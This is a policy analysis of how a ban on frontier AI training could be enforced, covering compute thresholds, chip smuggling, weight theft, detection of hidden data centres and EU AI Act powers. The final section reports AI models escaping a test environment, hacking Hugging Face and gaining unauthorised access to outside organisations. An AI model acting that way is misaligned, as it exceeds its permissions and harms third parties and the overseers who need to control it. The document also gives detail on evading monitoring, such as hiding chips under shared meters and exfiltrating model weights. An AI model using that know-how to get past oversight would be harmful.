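Breaking a ban could take much less computing power than winning the AI race, so a chipmaker's output as a share of Nvidia's does not show who could break one. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia that cost about $6.4 billion and holds chips equivalent to 81,000 H100s. That is 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Yet at the rate used in the first section, 81,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the most that MIRI's draft would allow, in under four hours, or in less than a day at a fifth of that speed.

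Whether Chinese developers can train frontier models entirely on Chinese chips is disputed. The food-delivery company Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 domestic chips, and *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is technically plausible. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented. It predicts that developers will prefer Western chips for at least the next few years but will accept the extra cost of domestic ones when they have to. Control of the supply chain can therefore keep China behind the United States but not below a fixed compute threshold.

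### How a compute threshold erodes

Suppose training a model to have a given ability takes 10²⁴ FLOP today, and better methods divide that requirement by *g* every year. The requirement falls to 10²² FLOP after ln 100 ÷ ln *g* years, or about 4.2 years if *g* is 3. A cluster of 16 H100s, the largest that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored, could then finish in a week the training that would take it two years today.

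*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an online essay from 2026, gives three similar estimates of *g*, the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls each year. Epoch AI found that this compute halves about every eight months, which makes *g* about 2.8. Dario Amodei of Anthropic guessed about 4 in 2025. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) put it at around 3.

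The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the three estimates measure different things. Only Epoch AI's researchers measured training compute. They compared more than 200 results for language models from 2012 to 2023 and calculated how much less compute later models needed to predict text equally well. Amodei gave an informed guess. *The Price of Progress* tracked the cost of running a model. It looked only at open models, to limit the effect of competition on prices, and then removed the effect of cheaper hardware.

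An outsider who wants to match an existing model may also progress much faster than the field as a whole. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* groups models by capability and tracks how much compute later models needed to reach the same level. Across the groups, the mean yearly improvement was close to 60-fold and the median was 16-fold. Excluding some questionable data lowered the mean to 44-fold but did not lower the median. The gap between the mean and median shows how much the estimate depends on which models and capabilities are counted. Some of the improvement probably comes from training on a stronger model's answers, and the total then omits the compute used to produce that stronger model.

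| Assumed progress | Yearly reduction in training compute | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP to fall to 10²² |
|---|---|---|
| Halving every eight months | 2.8-fold | 4.4 years |
| Figure used by Scher and colleagues | 3-fold | 4.2 years |
| Amodei's guess | 4-fold | 3.3 years |
| Catching up, median | 16-fold | 1.7 years |
| Catching up, mean | 60-fold | 1.1 years |

Small projects may benefit less than the table suggests. In a second paper, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tested important innovations separately and found that most of the gain came from methods whose advantage grows with the size of the training run. Small models had improved far more slowly than earlier estimates implied. Researchers also need chips for experiments to develop new methods, so a regime that limited both large training runs and experiments would slow the progress that makes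 capable systems possible below its threshold, though nobody knows by how much.

Regulators can respond by lowering the threshold, but each reduction brings more people under the rule. A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP affects a few companies with enormous clusters, while a limit of 10²² affects anyone with half a million dollars' worth of chips and a week to run them, including many universities.

### Why prices fall faster than training compute

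*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that the cost of using AI to reach a given benchmark score has fallen about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. The paper tracks the lowest cost of reaching particular scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill over three years. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents a question.

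The 13-fold figure measures the cost of each answer, while a compute threshold limits how much compute a developer uses for training. Using the figure in the threshold calculation would therefore give the wrong result, that 10²⁴ FLOP shrinks to 10²² in 1.8 years. A developer can even raise training costs to make later answers cheaper, by training a small model for much longer than usual.

Prices also fall because hardware improves and companies compete. *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference?* points out that competition stops lowering prices once they reach the competitive level, whereas technical progress may continue. Roodman and Bye found a slowdown of this kind. When a score is first reached, the cost of achieving it falls at a rate of 75-fold a year, but two years later the rate is 4.7-fold.

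When models take less compute to run, the same chips can do more work. This makes a small hidden cluster more useful to an outsider who already has a capable model, even if they never train one themselves.

### What export controls have stopped

The US restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China, which began in October 2022, are the closest thing to a real test of whether governments can keep chips from a determined buyer. They are an imperfect test because they were never meant to enforce an AI agreement and have changed repeatedly. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce a worldwide licensing scheme inherited from its predecessor, and that December it allowed some sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China.

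Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled chips and chips rented abroad make up almost half of China's AI compute. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, he and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is wide because researchers have to work from court documents, trade records and anonymous sources.

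Trade records provide separate evidence of possible smuggling. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At about $31,000 a chip, the difference would pay for roughly 100,000 chips. But two countries' records of the same trade often differ for reasons other than smuggling, and servers don't always contain restricted chips.

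Megaspeed, a Singapore company, shows how uncertain even a single case can be. Grunewald describes reports that it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. In an audit at the US government's request, Nvidia located about 86,000 of them. After visiting more warehouses, Nvidia said it had identified "substantially" all the chips. Megaspeed denies smuggling, and its business of renting chips in south-east Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese companies was generally legal. Separately, two people who know a Megaspeed executive say she helped arrange shipments that moved about 240,000 banned chips into China. By comparison, Grunewald thinks only about 40,000 H200s have arrived there legally since December 2025.

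Chips continue to reach China by several routes. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records and south-east Asian trade data to identify likely purchases by universities and shipments through neighbouring countries. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers found signs of Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips in Chinese models.

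Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, counts four federal cases since 2025, in which shell companies and false paperwork moved hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with smuggling AI servers to China. Grunewald notes that a Bangkok company in that case reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers. Those servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and Thailand has only a few hundred. In Singapore, the head of another Nvidia partner has pleaded not guilty to running a smuggling operation. In most of these cases, a little-known company ordered far more chips than its business would plausibly need and still received them.

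The United States now restricts renting computing power as well. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule that took effect on 19 November. Exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide significant computing power to companies based in China or owned from there. The rule also covers several other countries under US arms embargoes. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. Chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need a licence, though many American-owned buyers are exempt. BIS (2026), the agency responsible, said the rule aims to stop companies from using remote computing to get around existing limits on shipments.

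The limit for "significant" computing power is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot escape the rule by splitting a cluster between buildings. The limit is strict enough to slow a frontier laboratory, which trains on tens of thousands of chips. But 750 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 15 days, so the rule would not enforce an agreement like MIRI's.

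Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, expects the interval between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to rented chips, according to unnamed sources in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026). Grunewald cites financing documents indicating that Moonshot also rents banned Nvidia servers inside China, which the company disputes. If the forecast is right, the rule would slow Moonshot considerably but not stop it.

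The controls have worked fairly well for their purpose, which is to keep China's total computing power below America's, but badly as a ban. A violator who needs a thousand H100s needs less than one part in 20,000 of what Nvidia will produce in 2026, and smugglers have allegedly moved hundreds of times as many. A global agreement might do better, because Chinese authorities would help catch the smugglers instead of tolerating them. But there would still be a large stock of chips that nobody has tracked since they left the factory.

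### Copying a model instead of training one

The easiest way to obtain a capable model is to download one. The best open-weight models now come from Chinese developers and trail the best publicly available closed models by some months. The gap to the strongest systems is larger because American laboratories have models they have not released. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reported that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. Developers can tune a model to do well on familiar tests, so the lag in practical work may be longer.

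A downloaded model can also be trained further. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained existing open models on about 800,000 examples generated by its own larger models. This technique, called distillation, needs very little compute. By a common rule of thumb, training compute is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens. For a model with 32 billion weights and examples averaging 5,000 tokens, one pass through the examples takes about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP. That is less than a tenth of the threshold for monitoring training in MIRI's draft, and 16 H100s could do it in about 13 hours.

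Companies can also distil closed models by sending them many questions and training on the answers. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that on 8 September three American security agencies accused six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial scale". Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) reports that in July talks Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique.

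Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. One American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Both sides have an interest in their answer, since the American claim supports a crackdown and the other protects the developers' reputation. Chinese laboratories have also published important methods that distillation alone can't account for. A developer can close suspicious accounts and limit how much of its model's reasoning customers see, but a question meant for distillation can look exactly like an ordinary one.

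Theft would give an outsider the whole model. In 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the research organisation RAND described 38 ways to steal a developer's weights. They thought protecting weights against the most capable states would take years of further work.

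A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. Over an ordinary office connection of one gigabit a second, a thief could copy it in a little over two hours. If the developer's servers can send out only one megabyte a second, copying it takes more than 11 days, which gives security staff time to notice. Anthropic introduced limits on outgoing data for this reason in 2025. These limits don't stop an employee from carrying the model out on a disk. The stolen model could run on 16 H100s, which have a combined memory of about 1.3 terabytes.

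Export law adds little protection here. The January 2025 licensing scheme created a control category for the weights of advanced models, but the November 2026 rule removed it. Stealing weights remains a crime, but a thief who works for a foreign government has little reason to worry about American courts.

### Who could build one now

Very few actors could train a new frontier system. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion. The leading American companies could do it, and so could the US government if it took over their facilities. Chinese companies could build a system some months behind the frontier, and a state project that pooled their chips might do better. No other country has both the chips and a way to replace them without American or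 Chinese help. Wealthy states that buy Nvidia chips in large numbers could try, but their supplier could cut them off. Criminal groups could not realistically train a frontier system, though they might steal one.

Many more could match the best models of December 2025. Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4, a leading 2025 model from Elon Musk's xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would need a little over six months if the requirement has since fallen threefold, or about five weeks if it has fallen 16-fold, as the median catch-up estimate implies. The chips would cost roughly $300 million at 2025 prices, which large technology companies and dozens of governments could afford. Most outsiders don't need to spend that money, because an open-weight model that trails the frontier by less than a year is already about as good. For a system of that quality, *b* is close to 1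 for anyone with a server.

A ban on further frontier development would make it easier for outsiders to match the best existing models but harder to surpass them. Outsiders would have a fixed target, and the compute needed to reach it would keep falling. But law-abiding laboratories would also stop producing better models for them to download, distil or steal. To go beyond the models that existed when the ban began, an outsider would have to do its own research and train at full cost, which takes the large clusters that governments have the best chance of controlling.

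## Finding a hidden AI project

Inspectors have to check both that the sites a country has declared comply with the rules and that it has declared all of them. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) calls the first task correctness and the second completeness. In Iraq, inspectors checked the declared nuclear material but largely missed a weapons programme elsewhere.

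In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips from misuse, keeping newly made chips from leaving the system, and finding hidden computing capacity that already exists. They reviewed eight sets of proposals for international AI agreements and found that these focused mostly on monitored chips. Yet they expect the search for hidden capacity to fail first as dangerous systems need less compute.

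If inspectors cannot tell what a monitored data centre is doing, they can cut its power, however many chips it holds. If new chips start to go missing, governments can halt production at a few plants. Neither measure helps against a building that nobody has noticed. Smaller sites leave fewer traces, and there are more ordinary buildings that look like them. If the tracking of new chips worked, inspectors would only have to find the chips that were already hidden when the agreement began.

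### Checking the declared sites

The owner of a declared site can break the rules by lying about what its chips did, running an unreported job, or reporting a forbidden job honestly and hoping that nobody notices. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to detect these violations. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues think a determined state could get around the technical methods until engineers have done much more work on them.

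Power sensors are promising because training uses electricity in a distinctive rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) model a data centre's electricity use and show that a meter outside the chips can distinguish training from ordinary use of models. They also estimate what it would cost an operator to disguise the rhythm.

At large sites, inspectors have to account for nearly all of the computing done. At the rate used in the first section, 10,000 H100s perform about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. If an inspector could account for 99 per cent of that, the rest would still be enough for three training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft agreement.

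### Counting chips

Epoch AI estimates that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and has traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. It attributes about 1.1 million of the other 4.5 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Epoch AI has also identified the data centres that house about 3 million chips, or 15 per cent of the total.

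The chips Epoch AI could not trace may not be hidden, because it used only public sources and looked only for large sites. A government could demand sales records and search smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the 4.5 million and leave about a million unaccounted for. That figure is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, since one actor would have to hold all the missing chips to reach it. A commenter on *additional research for plan a*, a LessWrong discussion of a proposed US–Chinese pause, cites a median estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for a secret project, before allowing for detection.

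A limit of a million chips is still far too high to rule out a violation, since a thousand chips would be enough to break the training limit in MIRI's draft. Knowing who owns the chips also doesn't establish where they are. Nvidia knew Megaspeed had bought its chips but at first could not find all of them.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) nevertheless think governments should concentrate on tracking chips instead of looking for secret data centres. They believe a state that already had the chips could probably hide a cluster of 5,000, and could then link several such clusters for one training run. Chips are easier to track from the time they are made, because they come from fewer than 20 factories. Also, more than 80 per cent of the electricity data centres use goes to work other than AI, so inspectors who visited every data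 centre would waste most of their time.

Inspectors could count chips by hand and install cameras to make sure none were removed. Alternatively, a chip could report its location by answering signals from servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. But anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could send its answers from somewhere else.

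Auditors could start with paperwork. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes tracing a random sample of exported chips to their final sites through contracts, shipping documents and delivery records. Auditors would use a sample because chips pass through too many server builders, distributors and resellers for them to follow every chip. Certifiers of sustainable commodities already do something similar.

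Tracing a random sample of chips works well against large-scale smuggling. If smugglers diverted 1 per cent of chips and their records always revealed the diversion, a sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one diverted chip. But if smugglers took only 1,000 of the 5.9 million chips that Nvidia will make in 2026, auditors would need to trace about 18,000 to have the same chance.

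### Looking for buildings

Satellites can find large sites without the host country's permission, usually by spotting their cooling equipment. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, 10,000 H100s produce 10 megawatts of heat, which requires cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. The chips fit into about 2,000 square metres. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a small building with a row of them stands out.

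A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket. A site with 100 chips fits into a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. The researcher Joshua Clymer tested software that looks for data centres in satellite images. The software recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample but missed all four smaller ones.

Searching a whole country is also harder than recognising a data centre in a test image. If the software wrongly flagged one ordinary building in a thousand, a search of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States would produce about 5,900 false alarms. Inspectors would need other evidence, such as building permits or power records, to narrow these down. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, likewise treats satellite images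 as one independent check on incomplete lists of data centres.

Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the 10-megawatt figure rests on a single analysis of public images. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, but the figure assumes that the owner is not trying to hide. If the owner is trying to hide, Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they believe one at the top of that range would be hard to conceal.

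Developers may not need large sites much longer. Training normally happens in one or a few data centres because the chips must exchange results constantly. Newer methods let separate groups of chips exchange results less often. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites research in which large-scale training needed only a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between chips. It warns that within a decade governments could lose the ability to physically spot large training runs. Mueller, the most sceptical writer it discusses, argues that controlling AI compute would require total control of the world's distributed computing, which he considers unrealistic at best.

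### Searching electricity records

Parshall asked whether the power grid could reveal a training run split among many small sites. He began with a site of 16 H100s, the largest that MIRI's draft would leave unregistered. It would draw about 26 kilowatts around the clock, including cooling, which is as much as 20 American households use. A load like that would stand out in a home, so he focused on businesses.

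Parshall's test uses a customer's average load and its load factor, which is the average load divided by the peak. Most businesses close at night and have a load factor of about 0.5, while a site training AI day and night has one close to 1. Using a national survey, Parshall estimated that about 943,000 American commercial buildings average more than 25 kilowatts. Among buildings above 50 kilowatts, only 6 of 796 in a set of real measurements usually had a load factor above 0.9, as did fewer than ten of 492,000 in a nationally representative model. Even if the measured rate applied to all 492,000, inspectors would have only about 3,700 buildings to visit.

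Utilities already find hidden loads of this size. By the early 2010s, illegal cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year. Parshall estimates that they had 4,000 sites, each drawing 20 to 40 kilowatts. The utility compared the power entering parts of its network with the total on customers' meters and searched where the two did not match. It eventually cut the theft by more than 80 per cent.

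A site is harder to find if it shares a meter with a larger customer. Parshall assumes that the extra load would go unnoticed if it were no more than a fifth of the customer's total. On that assumption, about 235,000 American sites use enough electricity to hide 16 chips. Inspectors could not tell from the records which sites were hiding chips, so they would have to choose sites at random.

If *k* of *N* possible sites contain hidden chips and inspectors visit *n* of the *N*, the chance that they miss every hidden site is about (1 − *n*/*N*)ᵏ. Parshall calculates that a violator would need about 130 sites of 16 chips to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in two years. If these sites were hidden among 235,000 candidates, about 5,400 inspections would reduce the chance of missing them all to 5 per cent. Over two years, that is 2,700 inspections a year, and the US workplace safety agency already carries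 out about 30,000.

Inspectors therefore need to visit only 2.3 per cent of the candidate sites, because finding any one site exposes the project. Smaller training runs need fewer sites, so inspectors lose this advantage. The table shows the calculation for sites of 16 chips and a two-year search. The first three rows use Parshall's figures, and the last applies the same formula to a single site, which Scher and colleagues estimate could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in two years.

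| Size of the hidden training run | Sites needed | Inspections a year for a 95 per cent chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 1,300 | 270 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 130 | 2,700 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 13 | 24,000 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 1 | 112,000 |

Random inspection could enforce a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP at a reasonable cost, but it could hardly enforce the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in MIRI's draft. Inspectors would have to visit 95 per cent of the candidate sites to have a 95 per cent chance of finding a single hidden one.

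The calculation also assumes that every visit to a hidden site reveals the chips. If inspectors recognised them only half the time, they would need twice as many visits to catch the 130-site project. The list of candidates might be too short. When Parshall allowed for small sites hidden inside much larger customers, the number of inspections rose to about 6,700 a year for 10²⁶ FLOP and 40,000 for 10²⁵.

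Parshall covers only the United States and leaves out sites that generate their own power off the grid. He leaves the problem of extra chips hidden inside a declared data centre for later work. Most importantly, the method needs trustworthy records. A government can use it to find a company or criminal group on its own territory, but a government that runs the secret project itself may also control the records.

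### People who know

Someone has to install, repair and use the chips. Parshall estimates that each group of 16 chips needs about one hands-on repair a year, so a project with 130 sites would keep one or two technicians busy. Electricians, internet providers and staff at the host businesses might also notice signs of the project.

If each person who knows about a project has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in any year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one reports it that year is 18 per cent with 20 people and 87 per cent with 200. But real chances depend on loyalty and fear. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, yet its full scale stayed secret until 1989, so each person's chance of reporting it must have been tiny.

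Governments can try to make insiders more likely to report a hidden AI project. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests anonymous reporting channels, rewards, and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. It cites as a model the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives people who report financial offences 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects as a result. The commission has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

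Inspectors could also interview researchers and officials, as the chemical weapons ban allows. Lie detectors would add little, since scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening. Intelligence agencies could look for unusual hiring, payments or chip rentals. Baker and colleagues note that these methods need little new technology but consider their effectiveness unclear. Interviews, for example, fail if the people involved can lie convincingly.

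### Limits on research

MIRI's draft would also restrict research into more efficient training, which is much harder to detect than a large training run. Scher cites a study of the innovations behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of them required less computing capacity than eight H100s provide. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

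The researchers would be easier to find if they had to test their ideas on a larger scale. Many methods that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret group would need either a big hidden cluster or time on a monitored one. Scher considers it especially useful to check the code of training runs on monitored chips for undeclared methods. These checks would not stop a group with enough chips of its own.

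Scher lists 28 measures. Eight, including whistleblowing, search warrants and sting operations, are aimed at secret projects. Twelve apply to known organisations with the relevant skills, and include resident auditors, advance registration of research plans, and AI systems that read a company's code and report only possible violations. Five check what declared chips are being used for. The last three are meant to keep dangerous models, methods and data from spreading, which is prevention more than verification.

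Inspectors could also test new models for improvements that the permitted methods cannot explain. Finding one would be a reason to investigate, but not proof of a violation, because nobody can predict exactly how capable a model should be. Some models also recognise when someone is testing them, and this method cannot detect models that are hidden from inspectors.

Criminal penalties might reduce banned research even where inspectors cannot see it. Scher informally guesses that total effort would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level if researchers believed the authorities would enforce the ban. Investors and most companies would leave the field. The penalties would affect a secret state project much less, because its own government would protect the staff.

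Automation could weaken many of these measures. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, and possibly all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. A secret project could then manage with very few people, which would leave fewer potential whistleblowers and fewer experts to interview. It would still need chips, so Scher regards secret data centres as the most difficult problem.

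### The cost to privacy and secrecy

Electricity records reveal a lot about people who have nothing to do with AI. Sacramento's municipal utility gave police lists of customers who used more than 3.8 kilowatts on average, to help them find cannabis growers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued over the searches. A site with 16 H100 chips uses about seven times the 3.8-kilowatt threshold, so a search for AI chips could set a higher one and affect fewer homes. Parshall adds that American law protects businesses less strictly than homes from such searches.

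Measures against secret research would be more intrusive still. Scher warns that governments could use them to persecute opponents, suppress legitimate research or steal secrets. This risk is small for whistleblowing schemes and much larger for software that monitors researchers' computers. Baker and colleagues would limit verification to projects that use thousands of chips. Such a limit is harder to keep to when the threshold is lower, and MIRI's draft sets it at 16 chips.

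Governments have their own secrets to protect. Some data centres run classified networks, and Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that inspecting them would be politically difficult. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, concludes that there are workable ways to verify some agreements but that detailed rules on AI in weapons would face severe political obstacles. Coe and Vaynman's theory predicts that states will refuse inspection in these cases, which are also the ones where a state could most easily justify keeping inspectors out.

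### Detection time against breakout time

Detection is useful only if it leaves enough time to act, and that time depends on what the violator already has. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and that the fastest plan for a gigawatt site allows 12 months. Inspectors would therefore have some months of warning if the violator had to build a large site. But a violator with a thousand H100s already installed in a hidden hall needs only 12 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so inspectors would have to find the chips before training began.

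A project spread over many small sites is slower. If a two-year run used 130 sites, 2,700 random inspections a year would give inspectors an even chance of finding one within about six months. The violator could finish in one year by using 260 sites, but each inspection would then be twice as likely to find one, so the same 2,700 inspections a year would still give a 95 per cent chance of finding a site before the run ended.

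In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models a pause in AI development between two countries, one of which is six months behind the other. If the follower secretly resumes development, the leader has to discover this and restart its own programme before the follower catches up. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up. After a year it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. The time shrinks because both countries keep adding chips during the pause, which lets a secret project move faster even though the gap in capability stays the same. A detection system that takes ten months to find a secret project is therefore fast enough at first but too slow a year later.

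Gan also asks how much monitoring would deter the follower. In his example, compliance is worth 2.5 to a country, while a violation is worth 3.2 if it goes undetected and 1 if the other side discovers it in time. A 32 per cent chance of timely detection is enough to deter cheating, because it lowers the expected value of cheating to about 2.5. But a follower that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Cutting that to 5 per cent would take nearly eight times as much monitoring, which would leave both countries worse off than they would be without the agreement.

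As the time available to find a hidden project shrinks, inspectors must find such projects more often to deter them, which raises the cost of monitoring. In Gan's example, the agreement stops being worth its cost after about 19 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would last almost 32 months, and if it cost twice as much, the countries would never sign. Gan chose the payoffs in this example for illustration and assumed that computing capacity doubles every six months during the pause. An agreement that also limited the supply of chips would give inspectors more time.

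The model's main results also assume that the leader can restart its programme at once. If the leader needed three months to respond two years into the pause, inspectors would have less than three months to find the violation.

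## Stopping a system after it has been found

Once inspectors find a forbidden AI project, someone has to identify who is responsible, find a law that applies to them, order the work to stop and make sure it does. This can be quick within one country. Suppose France had made it a crime to train a large model without a licence, and police found such a project in a warehouse near Lyon. They could get a warrant, cut the power and take the chips, even before anyone knew who owned the shell company that had rented the building.

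The police would need to identify who was responsible before they could punish anyone or find out whether the model had already been copied elsewhere. Whoever leaked the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model in 2023 posted them anonymously. Investigators would have to trace payments, account records and chip sales to a person, and a foreign government that employed that person could refuse to help.

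Where enforcement fails depends on how the system came to be outside the rules.

| Why the system is outside | Where enforcement tends to fail |
|---|---|
| A state never joined the agreement | Other states have no legal power to order a halt, so they must persuade or coerce |
| A government secretly breaks the agreement | The violator controls the police and courts that would carry out the order |
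| A company secretly breaks the law | Mostly before discovery; afterwards, if the company or its model has moved abroad |
| The law exempts the system, for example because it is military | The regulator knows who runs it but has no power over them |
| The developer trained it below the compute threshold | The developer has broken no rule, so there is nothing to penalise |
| The developer uses it only internally | Powers that begin at release do not apply yet |
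| Someone has copied the weights | Nobody can find every copy or prove that a holder has deleted one |

### What the European Union can order

The European Commission's AI Office began enforcing the AI Act on 2 August, the Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Until then, European officials could examine a frontier model only if its developer agreed. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that OpenAI offered access while Anthropic was still under pressure to open its Claude Mythos model to EU institutions. A Commission spokesman said at the time that the new powers would secure that access if needed.

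*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that the AI Office's powers escalate in steps. The Office can first demand documents about a model and its training. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can require access to the source code. It can then ask the developer to make changes. Under *Article 93* (AI Act Service Desk), the Commission may tell a developer to comply with its obligations, reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

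Fines support each step. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 101* sets the maximum at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and a developer can be fined just for withholding information. Guidance from the European Commission applies the rules to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based and whether or not they charge for it.

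The AI Office has a small staff for this work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the evaluation unit at 36 people. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports slightly different figures from a Commission official: 145 staff in the whole office, including 38 on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff, subject to the 2027 budget. Christoph cites a recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030, and notes that few outside experts are qualified to help.

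The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models that the Act classes as a systemic risk had to answer extra questions. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026), so the evaluation unit had about one person for each company. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the requests as a preliminary step that may or may not lead to a formal investigation.

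Two incidents in the summer tested the AI Office. OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and Anthropic models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in late November, four months after the incidents, the Commission was still asking how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed, even though both companies were cooperating.

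It is also unclear whether the Act applies. Constantin reports that lawyers think its research exemption covers testing, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same doubt about models that escape. The exemption covers work done before a model goes on the market, so it is a weaker defence for a developer that already sells the model. But if the lawyers are right, an unreleased system could break into other companies' computers without making its developer subject to the Act's rules for general-purpose models. Criminal law would still apply to a person who intended the break-in, but apparently nobody did in these cases.

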